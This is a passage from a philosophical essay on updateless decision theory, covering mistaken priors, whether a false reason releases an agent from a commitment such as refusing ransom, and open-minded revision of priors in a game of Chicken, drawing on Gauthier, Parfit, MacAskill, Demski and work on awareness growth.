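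Demski replies that this holds only for alternative beliefs the agent can write down in full. Without knowing what Bob believes, Alice can think his beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has seen more. The Bayesian answers that Alice should treat Bob's beliefs as evidence when she learns them, which doesn't require a new prior. Demski objects that Bob's beliefs may be too large for Alice to represent in advance, but his main argument is a thought experiment.

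Suppose people knew exactly what they valued, could build an updateless AI to pursue it, and only had to choose its prior. The Bayesian wants to give it the human prior, but nobody knows precisely what that is. Suppose there are two candidates, and the AI will be able to tell which better represents people's beliefs, but people can't. Following an even mixture of the two would lead to a catastrophe, judged by the right prior. The Bayesian agrees that the AI should find out which candidate is right and then use it. Demski concludes that people are in the same position as the AI, since they are still learning which prior they endorse. He calls the correct prior "subjectively objective".

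In his comments on the essay, Wei Dai also doubted that priors are purely subjective. Another commenter recalled that Macé and colleagues' proposal for open-minded updatelessness let an agent revise its prior after philosophical reflection as well as after thinking of a new possibility.

In *Coherent Care*, Demski calls a decision problem calibrated for an agent if the agent's expectations match what objectively happens when it faces the problem. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks it unfair to judge a decision theory by agents with false beliefs about their situation. He acknowledges that this view isn't thoroughly subjectivist, since it gives decision problems objective probabilities. He also acknowledges that real agents can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances, and that Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee that they will become calibrated. He considers the need for a prior a real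 drawback of updateless decision theory, because causal and evidential decision theory don't need one in addition to the agent's current beliefs.

A strict subjectivist can still say that some artificial agents have the wrong prior, because an agent's prior can be compared with its designer's opinions. A person who forms her own prior may have nothing beyond her own opinions to compare it with. Suppose a designer believes that 1 predictor in 1,000 tosses a coin, but accidentally types 1 in 1,000,000. The agent's prior is coherent, and the agent has no other opinion about predictors to check it against. But it isn't the prior the designer meant to install, and by her own beliefs the mistake costs about $4,900 each time the agent faces the boxes.

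## Whether a false reason for a commitment releases the agent

An agent may find out that its designer was wrong. Suppose an agent never pays ransom because its designer believed that 99% of extortionists are perfect predictors. The agent has since established that the true share is 50%, and an extortionist now demands $100,000, threatening $1,000,000 in damage. The agent may seem obviously free to pay, since it knows that the belief behind its policy is false.

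### The argument for release

Step by step, the reasoning is:

1. The policy of refusing has authority over the agent only because the designer expected it to do better than paying.
2. She expected this only because she had a false belief about predictors.
3. A policy loses its authority if the expectation behind it rested on a false belief.
4. So this policy has lost its authority, and the agent may pay.

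A policy has "authority" here if it gives the agent a reason to follow it even when another action looks better given the agent's current beliefs.

The second premise is a factual claim, and it can be false even if the designer was mistaken. If the true share of predictors were 95%, she would still have been wrong, but refusing would have been the better policy because the break-even share is 90%. The attack doesn't establish the premise either. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, grants that a change in the world can change which policy is best, but he calls it "perverse" to say that a policy becomes the wrong one merely because the situation it was meant for has arisen. If 95% of extortionists are predictors, 1 in 20 will attack a refusing agent anyway, and the policy already allows for that. To establish the premise, the agent needs evidence about extortionists in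 general.

The first premise leaves out other possible sources of authority, such as the loyalty that *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* appeals to. Its narrator, facing Bomb, decides that bad luck doesn't entitle him to betray his past self. Loyalty might survive the discovery of a mistake, just as people often feel bound by promises they made for bad reasons. But an artificial agent never promised anything. In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Wei Dai imagines a selfish person who says he made no binding commitment and so may save himself. Dai didn't know how to answer him, short of showing that such selfish values are wrong. An agent that shares its designer's goals can't use that excuse, but it could still doubt whether loyalty to her means acting on a belief she would want to correct.

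The third premise is too broad. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, describes a buyer who offers $100 for an object when he should have known that the owner would accept $50. He realises his mistake after he receives the object. If he were someone who goes back on any offer he comes to think excessive, the owner would have had no reason to deal with him. Gauthier concludes that he should pay. Despite his mistake, if the object is worth $100 to him, he is no worse off than if he had offered nothing.

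### Better off than without the commitment

Gauthier contrasts this with someone who promises to meet an acquaintance "come what may", forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He would have done better not to promise, and if the acquaintance will hardly mind, it is rational for him to break his word.

Gauthier bases his test on the difference between the two cases. An agent should carry out a commitment if it expects to end up at least as well off as if it had never made one. Otherwise it should do whatever is best now, which may still be to keep its word, for example to protect its reputation. This standard is lower than the one used to measure the cost of the mistaken prior. The buyer's offer still binds him, even though it was $50 worse than the best one he could have made.

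In a footnote, Gauthier sets aside cases where someone changes their mind after learning that they were wrong about the situation, though he thinks his account offers a natural way to assess them. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the rescued traveller should pay the driver her $1,000 under Gauthier's test, because he would have died in the desert without the commitment. Suppose he then learns that the driver rescues everyone she finds and doesn't try to predict who will pay. He would have been rescued and kept his $1,000 without the commitment, so under the test he need not pay.

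If he learns only that the driver's forecasts are right 60% of the time, not 99% as he had thought, he should still pay. The commitment raised his chance of rescue from 40% to 60%, so it was worth having unless he values his life at less than about $1,670.

Gauthier reaches a different result for threats. Two farmers maintain a shared lane, and one wants to stop helping. The other threatens to let the lane go to ruin if the first one stops. If the threat fails and the second farmer carries it out, he has no usable lane. Without the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers to having no lane. So it isn't rational to carry out the threat, and a rational farmer who knows this can't sincerely make it.

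A refusal that fails to deter an extortionist is similar. The agent loses $1,000,000 by refusing, while an agent without the policy would have paid $100,000. Gauthier's test, applied to this one encounter, permits the agent to pay. But the test would permit this even if the designer had been right about the 99%, because it depends only on how the commitment turned out. Perfect predictors would then attack because they would foresee the payment.

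MacIntosh shows in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that some promises have the same problem. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody will cooperate with me if I commit to cooperating with him. If he doesn't, keeping my commitment leaves me worse off than if I had never made it. Gauthier's theory therefore rules out the commitment, even though it may have been a good bet.

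The test works better when applied to the agent's whole life, with the agent viewed as having a single commitment that covers every extortionist. Suppose 19 extortionists have stayed away and the twentieth attacks. Refusing him brings the agent's total loss to $1,000,000, whereas an agent without the policy would have paid $2,000,000, so the agent should refuse. If 10 of the 20 had attacked, refusing would have cost $10,000,000 in total, and the agent would be free to pay.

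Future encounters also count. If the first extortionist attacks, refusing costs $900,000 more than paying. By the designer's figures, the policy saves an average of $90,000 on each later extortionist, so the agent should refuse if it expects to meet at least ten more. If only half of extortionists are predictors, the policy loses money on average, and no number of later encounters would justify refusing. For an agent with many encounters, this version comes close to distinguishing a mistaken policy from a good one that had bad luck. But the agent must estimate how many extortionists stayed away, because it never meets them. An agent with few encounters may also drop a good policy after one unlucky encounter.

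### Rational to acquire, irrational to act on

Derek Parfit denies that the policy ever bound the agent, even if the reason for adopting it was true. He argues in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and irrational to act on it.

His main example has two people on a desert island, neither of whom can hide his intentions. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to keep the coconut and die. Parfit follows his later retreat through three principles, on which it is rational to act on a disposition if:

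- (A) one acquired it because one reasonably believed that it would make one's life go better;
- (B) one has reason to believe that acquiring it did make one's life go better;
- (C) one has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now.

The table shows how they apply to a designer's policy, assuming that her belief about predictors was reasonable, whether or not it was true, and that the agent has nothing more to gain from keeping the policy.

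| Principle | Belief true, policy has lost money | Belief false, policy has made money | Belief false, policy has lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | bound | bound | bound |
| (B) | free | bound | free |
| (C) | free | free | free |

None of the three frees the agent just because the designer was wrong. Under (A), a reasonable mistake makes no difference, and under (B), only the results matter. Under (C), the agent is free as soon as the policy stops being useful, even if the designer was right about everything.

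Parfit attacks (B) by adding that the disposition once saved the man's life and that a rescue party has just landed. If the man hands over the coconut, he will soon be free. By (B) he should still refuse, because the disposition has done him more good than harm, but Parfit sees no reason to die out of gratitude for a past benefit. Gauthier could avoid this result by adopting (C), but he would then lose his defence of promises, because being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement but often no longer helps when the time comes to keep it.

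MacIntosh raises a similar objection to Gauthier's 1994 theory. Once my commitment has induced you to cooperate, I would do better to form a new intention to defect, so the theory now recommends that intention. You can foresee this, so you will not cooperate in the first place. Dean's remark about situations a policy was meant for answers this kind of objection, and the answer seems good. I planned for your cooperation, so it gives me no new reason to reconsider, though learning that I was wrong about how you would respond might give me one.

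In *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, Darwall (1986) traces the dispute to the Inheritance Principle, that a fully rational person's acts inherit the rationality of the dispositions behind them. Gauthier starts from what a fully rational person would be disposed to choose. Parfit judges acts and dispositions separately, by how well each serves the person's aims, so he has no reason to expect the two judgments to agree. The argument for release matters mainly to those who accept some form of inheritance, because if Parfit is right, the agent should have paid the extortionist even if the designer's beliefs had been true.

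In Parfit's best case against inheritance, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his own manuscripts and beats his children. These acts achieve nothing, since the robber already knows about the drug. On Gauthier's view they would still be rational, because they come from an advantageous disposition. Parfit regards them as unwelcome side effects.

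This argument is convincing about the manuscripts, but refusing ransom is different because a predictor responds to the refusal itself and would attack if he expected payment. This defence of refusing weakens if fewer extortionists respond this way. If there were no predictors, refusing would be as pointless as burning the manuscripts.

Gauthier argued that people would do better if they accepted his view of rationality. Parfit replied that a useful belief can be false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, the belief would benefit them but still be false. Likewise, building an agent to believe that it remains bound by its commitment after it discovers its designer's mistake doesn't make that belief true, even if predictors treat such agents well.

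### Separate verdicts on the act and the agent

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill takes much the same position as Parfit. Under what he calls global expected utility theory, we evaluate acts, dispositions, rules and anything else by their expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by defecting, but both would gain if they both cooperated. MacAskill can say that defecting is the right act and that the right sort of person cooperates. He sees no contradiction in this, because the act of cooperating is irrational and only the disposition to cooperate is rational.

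On this view, learning that half of extortionists are not predictors changes only how we judge the designer's choice of disposition, since she should have built an agent that pays. Paying was already the right act once the extortionist had attacked.

Schwarz thinks an agent that has truly bound itself is like an automaton, carrying out its earlier plan without deciding anything. A rational agent might therefore, in his view, end up one-boxing in Newcomb's problem without ever rationally deciding to. If he is right, the question of release never comes up for a bound agent, while an agent that can still decide should pay a blackmailer $1 to escape ruin. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he calls it "insane" to refuse, because the victim can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

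*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* objects that MacAskill's approach misses some of what updateless agents can gain. If Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as a digit of π, an agent that has calculated the digit will give the rewarding branch no weight, even when it evaluates a whole disposition. Dai raises a different objection in the comments on the post. He would rather not concede that agents should make their future selves irrational before ruling out a simpler account on which agents always act rationally.

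Answering MacAskill in the comments, Demski grants that one can distinguish acts from policies but denies that this protects causal and evidential decision theory. He argues that in many problems, a follower of either theory who had to choose a procedure for later decisions would choose functional decision theory, whereas a follower of functional decision theory would keep it. In 2026 he added an argument about what an agent is. He thinks of an agent as a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, much as a shark's skin and an animal's heart serve the life of the whole animal. He concludes that good advice to an agent should not set its decisions against one another. MacAskill's advice does so, because he says that the designer should build a refuser and that the refuser should then pay.

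This argument is strong if the designer was right about predictors, but much weaker if she was wrong. An agent that pays because only half of extortionists are predictors wants the same thing she does and has better information about how to get it, so it is not working against her. In any case, Demski's argument doesn't require updateless choice. He allows that an agent might reasonably refuse a counterfactual mugging because it cares about the real world rather than the one where the coin landed heads.

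### "Unless my designer was wrong"

The designer could have avoided the problem by adding an escape clause to the policy, such as "refuse to pay unless my designer was wrong about predictors". When an updateless agent learns of the designer's mistake, what it should do depends on whether she included such a clause, rejected it or never considered it.

If she included it, the agent pays, and in doing so it follows its policy. It needs no argument for release.

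The designer might instead have rejected the clause because predictors would exploit it. Suppose the agent would pay after reading a credible report that half of extortionists are not predictors. A predictor could forge such a report, send it to the agent and then demand a ransom. By the designer's original figures, 99% of extortionists are predictors. If they all did this, the agent would lose $100,000 to each of them and $1,000,000 to each of the other extortionists, who send no report. The average loss would be $109,000 per extortionist, which is more than the agent would lose by always paying.

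The clause might still be worthwhile if forgery is rare. Suppose the designer gave a 1% chance to a world in which only half of extortionists are predictors and a genuine report shows this. The clause would save $400,000 per extortionist in that world, or $4,000 on average. In the other 99% of cases, it would lose $100,000 to every predictor able to forge a report. She should reject the clause if more than about 4% of predictors can forge one.

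If the designer rejected paying in response to such reports because it would attract forgers, an updateless agent refuses to pay even when a report is genuine and the agent suspects it is. The policy deters forgers only because the agent doesn't pay when it sees such reports. Gauthier defended an unqualified disposition to ignore threats in the same way. Parfit quotes him as saying that "any qualification" might have reduced the disposition's value in advance, and adds that if Gauthier allowed an exception for disastrous threats, he would have to allow similar exceptions for promises.

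But the designer's rejection of the broader clause covers only the cases she had in mind. If the agent has proof that nobody could forge, it has made a different observation, and her reason for the rejection doesn't apply. An updateless agent then has to check how a narrower clause would have scored.

If the designer never thought of a clause, the answer may still follow from her prior. She may have given some weight to the possibility that predictors are rarer than she expected, but forgotten to work out what the agent should do on learning that they are. The agent can finish the calculation and follow the result, even though nobody wrote that policy down.

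The question is open only if the designer's prior left the possibility out. For example, she may never have imagined that a gang might attack firms known for refusing to pay in order to frighten others into paying. The agent could still use the old prior to evaluate an escape clause, but signs of such a gang would be irrelevant under that prior, so the result would not reflect any judgement about how likely the gang was. Neither the policy nor the prior settles whether the agent should go on using a prior with that gap. If the designer had considered the gang and judged it impossible, an updateless agent would have to keep to that judgement, however bad it was.

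### What the agent can do and what its designer would want

An agent may be released from a policy but still unable to drop it. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) says that a disposition to keep agreements could be either a permanent psychological mechanism, such as a hypnotic compulsion, that makes people cooperate whatever they want at the time, or a new preference for cooperating that is strong enough to outweigh the gains from cheating. He argues that a mechanism would explain why people cooperate but would not make cooperating rational, and that anyone who could escape it should.

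An example Gauthier takes from Gregory Kavka shows why this matters when the original reason was false. A rich man will put $1,000,000 in your account at midnight if he believes you then intend to drink, at eight the next morning, a toxin that would make you ill for a day. You could have someone strap you down, with a tube in your mouth and a timer to release the toxin. Gauthier thinks it is better to make up your mind to drink it, because you get the same money without the unpleasant night. Making up your mind is also better if you learn at seven that the man pays everybody. By Gauthier's test, you then needn't drink, since you would have received the money without forming any intention, but if you were strapped down you would swallow the toxin anyway.

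Being unable to stop doesn't make an act rational. Parfit points out that if the man on the island can't bring himself to hand over the coconut, that may excuse him from some criticism, but it doesn't show he was right to keep it.

If the disposition is a preference, the designer's mistake may not matter to the agent. Suppose she gave it a strong dislike of paying extortionists because she thought this would deter most of them. The agent refuses because it hates to pay. Learning that few extortionists are predictors shows that she had a poor reason for giving it this preference, but not that the agent has a poor reason for acting on it. The first premise of the argument for release is then false, since the agent's reason to refuse does not depend on what she expected.

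If an extortionist has already attacked and nobody else will ever learn what the agent does, the designer will want it to pay $100,000 to save $1,000,000, whether 99% of extortionists are predictors or only 50%. Her wish shows that the attack was bad news, but it doesn't show that refusal was a mistaken policy. That depends on which policy she would have chosen before any attack if she had known the true share of predictors. At 99% she would still have chosen refusal, and at 50% she would have chosen to pay.

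The agent can't learn the answer by phoning its designer during an attack. She will tell it to pay in either case, so a predictor who foresees the call will attack.

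## Revising the prior when a missing possibility comes to light

A designer can't assign a probability to something she has never thought of. If her agent thinks of it later, the agent must either keep using a prior that omits it or build a new one. Macé and colleagues argue for building a new one and choosing the policy again, and they work out the consequences in a game of Chicken.

### Chicken with a crazy predictor

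Alice, the agent, and another driver head towards each other, and each can either dare (drive straight on) or swerve. The other driver can predict Alice perfectly. He moves first, and she sees his move before making her own. If he dares, Alice gets −1 by swerving and −10 by daring, since they crash. If he swerves, her best move is to dare, which gives her 0.

Once the predictor has dared, Alice would do 9 units better by swerving. But a normal predictor dares only if he foresees that she will swerve in response. If her policy is always to dare, he swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve whenever he dares, he dares and she gets −1.

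Macé and colleagues then introduce a "crazy" predictor, who dares regardless of Alice's policy. He could still be rational, since he may like crashing or may have wrongly predicted that she would swerve. Either way he is unresponsive, so her policy can't deter him. If his prior probability is *p*, always daring is worth −10*p* and yielding is worth −1, so daring is the better policy only if *p* is below 1/10. The ransom problem has the same structure, with $100,000 as the unit.

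A designer who never thought of crazy predictors would have Alice always dare. The cost depends on how common they really are:

| True share of crazy predictors | Always daring | Yielding | Cost of leaving them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 20% | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | 4 |
| 100% | −10 | −1 | 9 |

The opposite mistake, yielding for fear of crazy predictors who don't exist, never costs more than 1 unit.

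Macé and colleagues admit that such a predictor may be unlikely in this game, but they find the problem more plausible in bargaining, for example over what counts as fair.

### Thinking of a possibility and learning that it is true

Awareness growth means coming to conceive of a possibility that the prior did not include. Bayesian agents learn from evidence by conditioning, discarding the possibilities the evidence rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, point out that conditioning works within a fixed space of possibilities, whereas awareness growth changes the space.

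Conditioning can't help Alice if her designer left the crazy type out of her prior. The prior then gives the normal type a probability of 1, which conditioning never lowers. It also gives probability 0 to her opponent daring against a policy of always daring. If he dares anyway, conditioning requires dividing by zero.

The designer was unaware of crazy predictors, which is different from judging them impossible. As Schipper (2025) observes in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, someone who gives an event zero probability is certain that it won't happen and would bet everything they own against it, while someone unaware of the event has no view on whether it will happen.

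Philosophers distinguish two kinds of awareness growth. In a refinement, the agent splits a possibility it already knew about, as when Alice realises that some normal predictors read her code while others study her driving record. In an expansion, the agent adds a possibility that none of the old ones covered, such as the crazy predictor.

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew explains that nobody can plan for a particular case of awareness growth, because considering it already makes you aware of it. The designer therefore can't write a policy entry for the crazy predictor before she has thought of him. But Pettigrew also notes that an agent can be disposed to respond to something it isn't aware of. A designer could give her agent a general procedure for rebuilding its prior whenever it thinks of something new, without knowing what that will be.

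She could also reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of". Suppose she gives this catch-all 15% and guesses that half of the unknown types would dare regardless, while the others would behave like normal predictors. Always daring is then worth −0.75, so she still installs it. If she guesses 70% instead of half, it is worth −1.05 and she has Alice yield. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that catch-alls are well defined, because knowing what is left over seems to require grasping the whole range of possibilities. Even if they are, the designer has little to base her guess on. She still has to decide what Alice should do once she thinks of crazy predictors in particular.

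### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

A closed-minded agent ignores awareness growth and keeps to its plan. This makes it consistent over time, but Macé and colleagues consider it clearly undesirable when the prior leaves out something important. Keeping to the plan may also be impossible. If Alice discovers a rule that forbids the move she had planned, the plan doesn't specify what to do instead, so she has to pick the nearest permitted policy or reconsider.

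An open-minded agent replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at time 0, if it had been aware then of everything it is aware of now. Macé and colleagues define time 0 as the point at which the agent decided to become updateless. In their preferred version, *ex ante* optimal open-minded updatelessness, the agent then switches to the policy that scores highest under the new prior, choosing only among policies that fit what it has already done.

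They also define an unexploitable version that revises its policy in the same way unless this would let an opponent exploit it. In that case, it accepts only policies that were acceptable before its awareness grew.

Suppose Alice has had a policy of always daring, and seeing the other driver dare makes her think of the crazy type for the first time. The table shows what she does next and what each response is worth on average under the new prior. The last row adds an updateful Alice for comparison.

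| Alice is | If the new prior gives the crazy type 1/2 | If the new prior gives the crazy type 1/20 |
|---|---|---|
| closed-minded | dares, −5 | dares, −0.5 |
| open-minded, *ex ante* optimal | swerves, −1 | dares, −0.5 |
| open-minded, unexploitable | dares, −5 | dares, −0.5 |
| updateful | swerves, −1 | swerves, −1 |

The column for 1/20 shows that an open-minded agent is still updateless. If Alice's policy is to dare even after thinking of the crazy type, a normal predictor will have foreseen this and swerved, so she can work out that the driver in front of her is crazy and that they are about to crash. She dares anyway, because that policy scores −0.5 under the new prior and yielding scores −1. Seeing him dare led her to revise the prior, but she didn't count it as evidence in the revision.

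Which possibility comes to mind also matters. Macé and colleagues mention that Alice might instead suspect that her senses had deceived her and that he had really swerved, which would give her no reason to swerve.

### Daring on purpose

A normal predictor can take advantage of an open-minded Alice. If her new prior would give crazy predictors a probability above 1/10, he foresees that seeing him dare would make her think of them and swerve, so he dares. She gets −1 against him, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Yielding is the best policy under her new prior whichever type he is, so he doesn't have to convince her that he is crazy.

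Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if, for some priors and some adversary, the adversary does best by making the agent aware of something, and the agent's new best policy then earns less against that adversary than its old one would have. Alice meets both conditions when her revised prior is above 1/10.

The only unexploitable policy available to her is always to dare. Above 1/10, however, that policy isn't *ex ante* optimal, so she can't have both properties. By yielding, she loses 1 unit to each normal predictor and saves 9 units with each crazy one, for an average gain of

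9*p* − (1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 1

At *p* = 1/2 the gain is 4 units, which equals the loss the designer's omission would otherwise have caused. Macé and colleagues prefer the *ex ante* optimal version for this reason, and they seem right. An agent that insists on never losing to normal predictors crashes as a result. Alice also loses nothing by thinking of the crazy type late. If she had known about it from the start, she would have chosen to yield, and normal predictors would still have dared.

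This defence works only if opponents can't manipulate the new prior. The time 0 standpoint protects Alice against one form of manipulation. Suppose the right prior probability for crazy predictors is 1/20. If she took each dare as evidence that they were more common, a normal predictor could raise her estimate above 1/10 by daring. Since she asks only what she should have believed at the outset, his dare doesn't raise her estimate, so he swerves.

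She has less protection against an opponent who chooses what she becomes aware of. Suppose he tells her about crazy predictors, and she builds a prior that gives them a 15% probability. If she had also considered that a licensing authority might keep most of them off the road, she would have given them 5%. He doesn't mention the authority, so she yields. Yielding is optimal under her prior, but daring would have scored 0.5 units higher under the fuller one.

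An open-minded agent may also decide to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would need at least one of three reasons: open-mindedness takes more computation, it might lead the agent to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't endorse now, or others treat closed-minded agents better. For example, other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make the policy a more effective commitment.

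The last reason could matter a lot in a race to commit. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, and Macé and colleagues fear that similar pressure could push early AI systems into commitments before they have considered much. An open-minded system could commit early and still fix its policy later. But opponents who know this may trust the commitment less and look for new ideas that would make the system change its mind.

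### How much weight the new possibility gets

Whether Alice swerves depends on the probability her new prior assigns to the crazy type. Macé and colleagues leave open how to set it. As an example, they use the principle of indifference, which would assign 1/2 each to the crazy and normal types, but they call this unrealistic. More realistically, she might consider which evolutionary processes could have shaped her opponents and how often each would produce a crazy one.

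Indifference would also be easy to manipulate. An opponent who mentioned drunk, suicidal and fanatical drivers as three separate types could raise Alice's total probability for crazy predictors from 1/2 to 3/4 without telling her anything about how common they are.

The best-known general rule is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed. An agent following it keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities it already knew about. Suppose Alice's prior originally assigned 60% to predictors who read her code and 40% to those who study her driving record. If she now assigns 50% to crazy predictors, she should assign 30% and 20% to the other two types.

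The rule doesn't set the probability of crazy predictors at 50% or any other figure, so it doesn't settle whether Alice should swerve. There are counterexamples even to its modest requirement that the old ratios stay the same.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, imagines a guest in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. The guest hears singing in the shower and assigns probability 1/2 to the landlord singing and 1/2 to Bob singing. Since Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, "a tenant is singing" also gets 1/2. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism keeps "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" equally likely, because they were before, so the probability that the other tenant is singing must be 0.

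One could restrict the rule to certain pairs, but Mahtani concludes that no purely formal restriction can make it work, because two cases with the same form need opposite treatment. In the landlord case, it seems natural to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and let the probability of "a tenant" rise. In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and I believe that the tails side always shows a lion. I then realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If I kept heads and the lion equally likely and gave Stonehenge 20%, heads would fall to 40% and tails would rise to 60%, which is absurd for a fair coin. Heads and tails should keep their ratio, and only the lion should lose probability.

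The same difficulty arises with predictors. Suppose a designer gives 1/2 to meeting a predictor and 1/2 to meeting an unresponsive opponent, and she knows only of predictors that read code. Her agent then realises that some predictors might run simulations instead. If she chose 1/2 because she could think of one type of each, the probability of a predictor should probably rise, as with the tenants. If she had measured how often opponents respond to an agent's policy, it should stay at 1/2, as with tails. The old prior is the same in both cases, so an open-minded agent also needs to know how its designer arrived at it.

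Mahtani's own explanation is that people often have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A guest on a first visit to what looks like shared accommodation would hardly be surprised to meet another tenant, but an old friend of the household would be astonished. These attitudes could guide the new prior. Alice could ask what her designer would have said at the outset if somebody had mentioned crazy drivers, provided that the question has an answer and she can discover it.

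Steele and Stefánsson argue that becoming aware of a new possibility can make one old possibility more likely relative to another. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner, who claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house, and suspects an affair. Another friend suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party, which makes an affair seem less likely relative to warm friendship.

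Another example involves a refinement. A filmgoer doesn't know whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that its language might be easy or hard. She expects easy language because the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so she raises the probability of a thriller relative to a comedy. She already had most of what she needed for this inference, but she couldn't make it until she thought of the language's difficulty.

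A defender could split these cases into two steps, where the person first takes in the new idea without changing the old ratios and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be an odd piece of learning with nothing to prompt it. They accept that the ratios should stay the same when the new idea is irrelevant to the comparison, which is often the case. *Awareness revision and belief extension*, by the philosopher Joe Roussos, offers a reformulated rule that can handle cases like Mahtani's. The rule depends on how an agent matches its old propositions with its new ones, and Roussos proposes that the agent match them in the way that disturbs as little of its earlier reasoning as possible.

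Schipper gives a different reason why the ratios might change. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a prior that makes two possibilities equally likely and 10% confident in one that makes the first twice as likely as the second. It acts on whichever prior it is most confident in. When it thinks of a new distinction, the favoured prior splits into ten versions with 9% each, while the other prior still has one version with 10%. The agent switches to that other prior without having learned anything about the two old possibilities. This result depends on acting on a single prior, since an agent that averaged its priors, weighted by confidence, would give the first possibility about 51.7% both before and after.

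Pettigrew doubts that any rule will settle how an agent should revise its prior. He takes six arguments for conditioning, extends them to awareness growth, and finds that they no longer agree. Some put no constraint on the new probabilities. Others require only that an agent's old opinions be an average of the opinions it might move to, which permits almost anything in a single case. The rest would keep the old probabilities unchanged in cases of refinement, which he finds too strict. If he is right, two open-minded agents with the same designer and the same evidence could reasonably build different priors, and one might swerve in a situation where the other would crash.

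### If the designer knew the possibility but misjudged it

Suppose the designer considered crazy predictors but gave them a probability of 2% when she should have given them 50%. She has Alice always dare, and Alice loses 4 units a game because of the mistake, just as she would if the designer had left crazy predictors out. An open-minded agent can repair the omission the first time another driver dares. It can't correct the 2% this way, because it already knows about crazy predictors, so it ends up losing more than an open-minded agent whose designer never thought of them.

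Read literally, the definition has an even odder consequence. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of anything new, it replaces its whole prior with the one it should have had. If Alice happened to think of a defect in her eyesight, she could also correct the 2%. It is hard to see why a thought about her eyes should be what allows her to correct a figure about other drivers.

Macé and colleagues recognise part of the problem and want to extend their account so that discovering a better principle for setting priors also triggers revision. Demski goes further in his essay on open-minded updatelessness, where an AI with two candidates for the human prior revises as it learns which one is right, even if it has thought of nothing new.

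Pettigrew's account also allows for this. In his view, a prior has authority over someone only as long as they continue to see the world through it, and various shocks can make them stop. New possibilities do this more often than new evidence, because people have usually considered in advance that they might receive the evidence. But evidence can also do it, as can realising that one formed the beliefs arbitrarily. Usually only part of the prior loses its authority. For example, learning of a new political position may unsettle someone's views about a friend's politics, but not their estimate of how many white rhinos are left.

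Pettigrew says that no norm governs when a prior should lose its authority. A designer still has to decide when her agent will revise its prior, because a predictor will try to foresee this. If the agent revises whenever experience makes the prior look wrong, it is simply updating, and normal predictors will dare in order to give it that experience.

A better test, as with Bomb, is whether the agent could justify the correction without relying on anything its opponents have done since time 0. It could if the designer made a typing error or ignored a report, and revising the prior would then be no more dangerous than after awareness growth. If 2% was reasonable on her evidence and the only evidence for 50% comes from later games, the agent should keep its prior. Its policy can still respond to those games if the prior gave some probability to a world full of crazy predictors.

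This test treats the omitted type and the misjudged type alike, but it requires the agent to separate new evidence from better reasoning about old evidence, which may be difficult in practice. The test is even harder to apply to mathematical facts, such as the digit of π that can replace Omega's coin. An agent that proves what the digit is has neither thought of a new possibility nor observed anything, and Macé and colleagues set such cases aside.

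### Punishing agents that revise

In the comments on Demski's essay, Martín Soto asks why anyone should expect revising the prior to be safe. Updateless agents avoid updating because others may reward or punish them for it. An agent's beliefs about its own prior are also part of the world, so others could punish it for changing those too. Soto sees this as a case of a general trade-off between learning and the strategic gains from not updating.

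Demski replies that he is comfortable assuming such punishers away to get clean theoretical results, as long as the resulting theory copes "somewhat sanely" when they exist. This is a fair way to do theory, but a designer needs to know how common punishers are. Suppose half of the drivers are crazy, so open-mindedness gains 4 units in each game of Chicken, and each punisher takes 20 units from any open-minded agent it meets. Open-mindedness is then a net gain only if the agent meets fewer than one punisher for every five games.

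The open-minded rule copes sensibly with some punishers. If Alice becomes aware that someone fines agents who are open-minded when they meet him, she can rebuild her prior, see that the fines outweigh the gains and become closed-minded before they meet. Macé and colleagues expect an open-minded agent to give up open-mindedness in cases like this. Becoming closed-minded doesn't help against someone who fines any agent that was ever open-minded, because Alice already has been by the time she thinks of him.

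## Designs that allow for a mistaken prior

The open-minded agents of Macé and colleagues can repair a prior that leaves out a possibility. But a designer may also have given the wrong weight to a possibility she knew about. Several proposals would limit the damage from one or both mistakes. All give up some of what an updateless agent gains from real predictors, so a designer has to consider what she would lose if her original beliefs were right.

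### Updating after a delay

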